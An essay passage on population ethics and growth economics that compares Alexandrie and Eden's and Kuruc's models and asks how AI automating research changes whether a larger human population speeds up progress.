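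Alexandrie and Eden compare disasters by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction scores 100/100, or 1. A disaster that kills 10 percent of people now and, after a recovery, reduces the total number of present and future lives by 2 percent scores 0.2. If the population never recovers, the disaster scores 1, the same as extinction. Alexandrie and Eden assume governments already spend on each risk until another dollar would save the same number of present lives whichever risk it went to. Under that assumption, a longtermist needs only this ratio to decide where to spend the next dollar.

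Whether numbers recover depends on why people have children, and Alexandrie and Eden try three models.

- **Social norms.** If custom fixes the size of families, a population that loses half its people stays half as large as it would have been.
- **Malthus.** Survivors have more land and other resources each, so they have more children until the population is back at its limit.
- **Barro and Becker.** In this standard economic model, survivors earn higher wages. They can afford more children, but time spent on children costs them more. With typical values, losses below about 13 percent partly heal and larger ones get worse.

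If a war destroys half of all capital and natural resources along with half the people, the population does not recover in any of the models, because wages and wealth per person stay the same. Alexandrie, summarising the version published as a book chapter in 2025, wrote that "nothing guarantees recovery". One objection, made in a Forum post about the chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, is that spending rarely protects against only one size of disaster. Preparing for pandemics makes both mild and deadly ones less likely, which makes the two harder to compare.

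A gain in population can be permanent if a loss can. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that saving a life with malaria nets costs $5,000. They add $40,000 of capital to keep wealth per person from falling, so permanently adding one person to the population costs $45,000. Spending $100 therefore adds 0.0022 of a life, which permanently raises a population of 8 billion by a tiny percentage. If 10^24 people are still to come, that increase adds about 275 billion lives. They compare this with an estimate of 200 million lives for $100 spent on preventing biological catastrophes. They warn against taking the result literally, since it requires Barro and Becker's model to hold forever.

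It also depends on a future in which that model is hard to believe. At the recent rate of about 140 million births a year, a billion years on Earth would produce around 10^17 people, a tiny fraction of 10^24. Nearly all of the 10^24 would have to live in space or as digital minds, and the 2022 report predicts that today's birth rates would stop mattering in those futures.

In Alexandrie and Eden's calculation, each additional person today adds more than 100 trillion future lives, compared with at most one in Kuruc's formula. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well humanity is doing at each moment. An additional person in Alexandrie and Eden's calculation raises the whole curve slightly, because that person's descendants keep the population larger for good. In Kuruc's formula, an additional person adds one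 life's worth of area at the end of the curve.

Alexandrie and Eden also assume that a larger population does not bring extinction sooner. If a deadly invention arrives after a fixed number of lives have been lived, even a permanent increase in population adds no lives to the total, while preventing the extinction keeps its full value. So population growth compares worst with preventing extinction in the cases Kuruc considers most likely, though none of these authors makes this comparison.

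## If AI does the research

The results so far all assume that people do the research. The automation objection is that if AI systems took it over, the number of people might no longer affect how fast knowledge grows, and population size would then stop governing the speed of history.

The 2022 report on the Effective Altruism Forum contains a broad version of this argument, that over thousands of years either advanced AI or digital people will probably drive all economic growth. On this view, births matter much for growth only if that change takes centuries. In the 2025 debate, one commenter expected AI to make up for the growth lost to a modest population decline. Another thought that if artificial general intelligence arrives and doesn't kill everyone, people could hand most productive and creative work over to it, and a bigger population would lose its advantage. *Artificial Intelligence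 and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who expects world population to peak in about thirty years. He thinks that if human-level AI becomes cheap enough before the decline goes too far, machines can replace "the disappearing humans" and growth can continue.

### Adding AI to the equation

The objection becomes exact once AI has its own term in the idea production function. Let R be the research effort of AI, measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work:

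Ȧ/A = α(sN + R)^λ A^(−β).

Suppose λ is 1, 10 million people do research, and AI does the work of another 90 million. Doubling the population then raises total research effort from the equivalent of 100 million people to 110 million, or by 10 percent. Without AI, it would raise effort by 100 percent.

Adding R to sN treats AI and people as substitutes. AI might instead multiply what each researcher gets done, as a better microscope does, in which case doubling the number of researchers would still double the research. Or people might remain a bottleneck. If each unit of AI needs its own researcher to direct and check its work, 10 million researchers can use only 10 million units, and the other 80 million go unused.

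The table compares these cases for a world whose population doubles from 8 billion to 16 billion. The numbers are made up, and the amount of AI stays at 90 million wherever it is a separate input.

| What AI does | Effort with 8 billion people | Effort with 16 billion | Effort per 1,000 people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies each researcher's work by ten | 100 million | 200 million | 12.5 and 12.5 |
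| Substitutes for researchers | 100 million | 110 million | 12.5 and 6.9 |
| Needs one researcher per unit | 10 million | 20 million | 1.25 and 1.25 |

Kuruc's accounting by person-years depends on the last column, the amount of research that accompanies each year of human life. When AI multiplies people's work or people remain the bottleneck, that amount doesn't change with population, and his neutral result survives. When AI substitutes for people, it falls by 45 percent. For constant N and R, his formula becomes

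A(i) = (A(0)^β + βα(s + R/N)i)^(1/β).

Since R/N shrinks as N grows, every person-year in the larger population is lived with less knowledge available. Kuruc does not derive this, but it follows from adding R to his equation. In his framework, the automation objection therefore implies that a smaller population is better for the average life, although people usually raise the objection to show that population size doesn't matter.

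The multiplying case holds only if AI gets better because people have accumulated more knowledge, and not just because time has passed. Kuruc already allows the share of people in research to depend on accumulated knowledge, and the same algebra covers a tool that makes each researcher more productive. If AI improved on a fixed schedule regardless of population, a larger population would live more of its years with the weaker tools.

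### AI as a multiplier of human research

Almeida and colleagues model how growth changes when AI makes human researchers more effective. In one of their models, AI helps researchers rule out dead ends, which raises λ, the returns to simultaneous research. Discovery then becomes more sensitive to the number of researchers. Losing 1 percent of them slows discovery by 1 percent when λ is 1 and by about 2 percent when λ is 2. As AI keeps improving, growth explodes if the population is growing and collapses if it is shrinking. Only a constant population allows steady growth. In this model, AI makes population decline more damaging, the opposite of what the objection predicts.

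Another of their models has two kinds of knowledge, general knowledge and knowledge of AI, each of which makes researchers in the other field more productive. If the number of researchers in both fields grows at rate n, long-run growth satisfies

g = (λ/β)(g_AI + n) and g_AI = (γ/θ)(g + n),

where γ and θ do for AI research what λ and β do for research in general. Take both ratios as a third, which is Jones's estimate for the economy as a whole. With researchers increasing by 1 percent a year, knowledge grows by 0.5 percent a year, against 0.33 percent without AI. With a constant number of researchers, growth still fades to nothing. It explodes only if the two ratios multiplied together reach 1.

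Almeida and colleagues conclude that AI alone may not be enough to keep accelerating the growth of ideas, and that a growth explosion is not imminent. In both of these models, though, AI only multiplies the work of human researchers, so research would stop if people stopped doing it. That is a reasonable way to describe AI as a tool, but it leaves out the case the objection is about, in which AI does research without people.

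### Who pays for the machines

Even AI that works alone may depend on population, because somebody has to pay for the chips and the electricity. Suppose the world spends a constant share of its output on research AI, and output is proportional to A × N. (This leaves out natural resources.) AI effort is then R = ρAN, where ρ reflects the share spent and the price of AI, and with λ at 1 the production function becomes

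Ȧ/A = α(s + ρA) N A^(−β).

N again multiplies everything, so reaching a given level of knowledge takes the same number of person-years whatever the population. This would hold even if s were zero and no human did any research, as long as people still produced the output that paid for the machines. Kuruc does not make this argument, but Kuruc's small model of the market for ideas supports it. If firms in that model hired AI to search for ideas at a fixed fraction of the wage, the number of ideas would still rise in proportion to the number of buyers.

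A formula from Jones, which Almeida and colleagues report, has the same property. Let machines take over a share a of research tasks. As knowledge grows, each researcher has more machinery to work with, which offsets part of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ at 1, long-run growth is

g = n/(β − a).

If β is 3 and population grows by 1 percent a year, knowledge grows by 0.33 percent a year with no automation, 0.4 percent with half of research tasks automated and 0.5 percent with all of them automated. If population is constant, knowledge can't keep growing at a steady rate. An explosion requires the automated share of tasks to reach β, which is impossible if β is above 1. In Jones's example β is 0.66, so automating 66 percent of research tasks would be enough.

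So β matters a great deal here, although it made no difference to Kuruc's main result, and estimates of it differ widely. Almeida and colleagues cite work by Bloom and others that implies a β of about 3.1. They also cite Klüppel and Knott, whose estimates imply a value slightly below zero, which would mean that ideas are not getting harder to find and that growth does not need a growing number of researchers.

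People drop out of the equations completely if machines also do the rest of the work. Output is then A × K, where K is the stock of machines, and K also replaces the researchers in the idea production function. Machines can build more machines, so the workforce grows without births. Almeida and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that an AI capable of this belonged to science fiction, although they cited other economists who thought it plausible this century. Without such an AI, the objection holds only if something stops spending on research AI from rising with the number of people producing and buying things. A shortage of chips or electricity could do that.

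A larger population can spread fixed costs over more people even if AI does the research. Geruso and Spears's point that a bigger market attracts more drugs holds whether people or AI discover them. Kuruc similarly argues in his 2026 chapter on the environment that a sea wall costs the same whether 100 million or a billion Americans share the bill. AI could make such public works cheaper, but the cost per person would still be lower in a larger country.

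### What Kuruc has said about AI

Kuruc does not answer the automation objection in his Oxford slides, either 2024 version of his paper, or his 2026 chapter. He mentions AI only as a danger in the slides and both versions of the paper, and not at all in the chapter. In the November 2024 version, he notes that more productive researchers, or a larger share of people in research, would also produce more ideas, but he sets both aside to isolate the effect of population size. In the chapter, he writes that the technologies and institutions that could solve environmental problems "do not fall from the sky. People build them." This argument seems to leave little room for automated research.

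Kuruc has been more direct about AI and economic growth. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he responded to a post about economists' forecasts, which included growth of 3.5 percent a year. The post's author suspected that the economists hadn't thought much about AI. Kuruc replied that they seemed to have been chosen because they worked on its effects, and that 3.5 percent was higher than it looked. He guessed that without AI, most economists would expect growth to slow, partly because of demographic change and because ideas are getting harder to find. Growth in 2050 might then be about 1.75 percent, and he called it "a big deal" that rapid progress in AI would double it.

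This comment is about growth per year, not growth per life, but it gives a rough idea of how large R might be. If the doubling came entirely from faster research, with λ at 1, AI would be doing at least as much research as people by 2050. Doubling the population would then raise research effort by half at most, if the amount of AI stayed the same. But part of the additional growth would presumably come from automating ordinary work, and that part isn't evidence about R.

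### When population no longer sets the pace

Kuruc's paper covers the case in which population size has no effect on progress (λ = 0), because some growth models have that property. If the total number of lives is fixed, a larger population then makes the average life worse, because more people live before the discoveries are made. He adds in a footnote that it would be best for as much of humanity as possible to live late, and he calls the case unrealistic. AI that set the pace of research by itself would make it realistic, though this is an inference from his paper and not something he has proposed.

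In his example of two histories, 20 billion people live for 100 years each, either all at once or 10 billion in each of two centuries. If AI produces the life-improving invention in year 50 regardless of population, the larger population lives 1 trillion person-years before the invention and 1 trillion after it. The smaller one lives 0.5 trillion before it and 1.5 trillion after it. If a year of life is worth 1 before the invention and 2 after it, the average year is worth 1.5 in the larger population and 1.75 in the smaller.

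If the invention kills everyone in year 50, the comparison reverses. By then the larger population has had 20 billion lives and the smaller one 10 billion, all cut short at the same age. When people do the research and λ is 1, neither history has this advantage.

This affects Kuruc's formula for the value of adding a person, p_exo × u_I. The formula gives little weight to an additional birth if humanity will probably destroy itself, because the birth also brings the end closer. But if AI develops the deadly technology on its own schedule, births don't affect the date of the catastrophe, just as they wouldn't affect the date of an asteroid strike. Anyone who expects such an ending should therefore count it towards p_exo, even though it is human-made, and this could raise the value of an additional person well above a tenth of a life. On the total view, automated research can weaken the argument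 from ideas while strengthening the argument from the number of lives. Digital people would change this, since their numbers could far exceed any difference in births.

The number of people may still affect how soon AI takes over research. The 2022 report acknowledges that a larger population might bring digital people sooner by doing more research. But births today could matter in this way only if the takeover is decades away. Kuruc notes in his 2026 chapter that about 75 percent of the people living in the United States in 2050 will be over 24, and so were born before 2026. A 10 percent fall in births would make the 2050 population only 2.5 percent smaller, and most of the missing people would be children. He uses these figures to argue that low fertility comes too late to help the climate. They also mean that few people born from now on will do research before 2050.

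Kuruc and his co-authors simulated an immediate return to replacement fertility in every country now below it, and found that world population in 2100 would be 17 percent larger. If AI did nine-tenths of all research by then, and the amount of AI didn't depend on population, the additional people would raise research effort by less than 2 percent.

### When people remain the bottleneck

AI may multiply people's work in some kinds of research, replace it in others and be limited by it in others still. It multiplied people's work in a 2023 experiment that Almeida and colleagues cite. Teams that brainstormed with the language model GPT-3 came up with more ideas, and more creative ones, than teams without it.

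They also cite a study of bioscience researchers from the same year, which points to a bottleneck. AI took up more of the researchers' time because they had to check and standardise the data and prepare, repair and supervise the laboratory robots. Both studies looked at AI as a tool for human researchers, so they are weak evidence about AI that does research alone.

If AI proposes ideas faster than anyone can test them, the effect of population depends on what slows the testing. If there are too few people to run experiments and check results, more researchers would speed it up, and progress would still depend on population. But more researchers would not make cells grow faster, so if testing is slow for that reason, the wait becomes one of the fixed delays that favour a smaller population.
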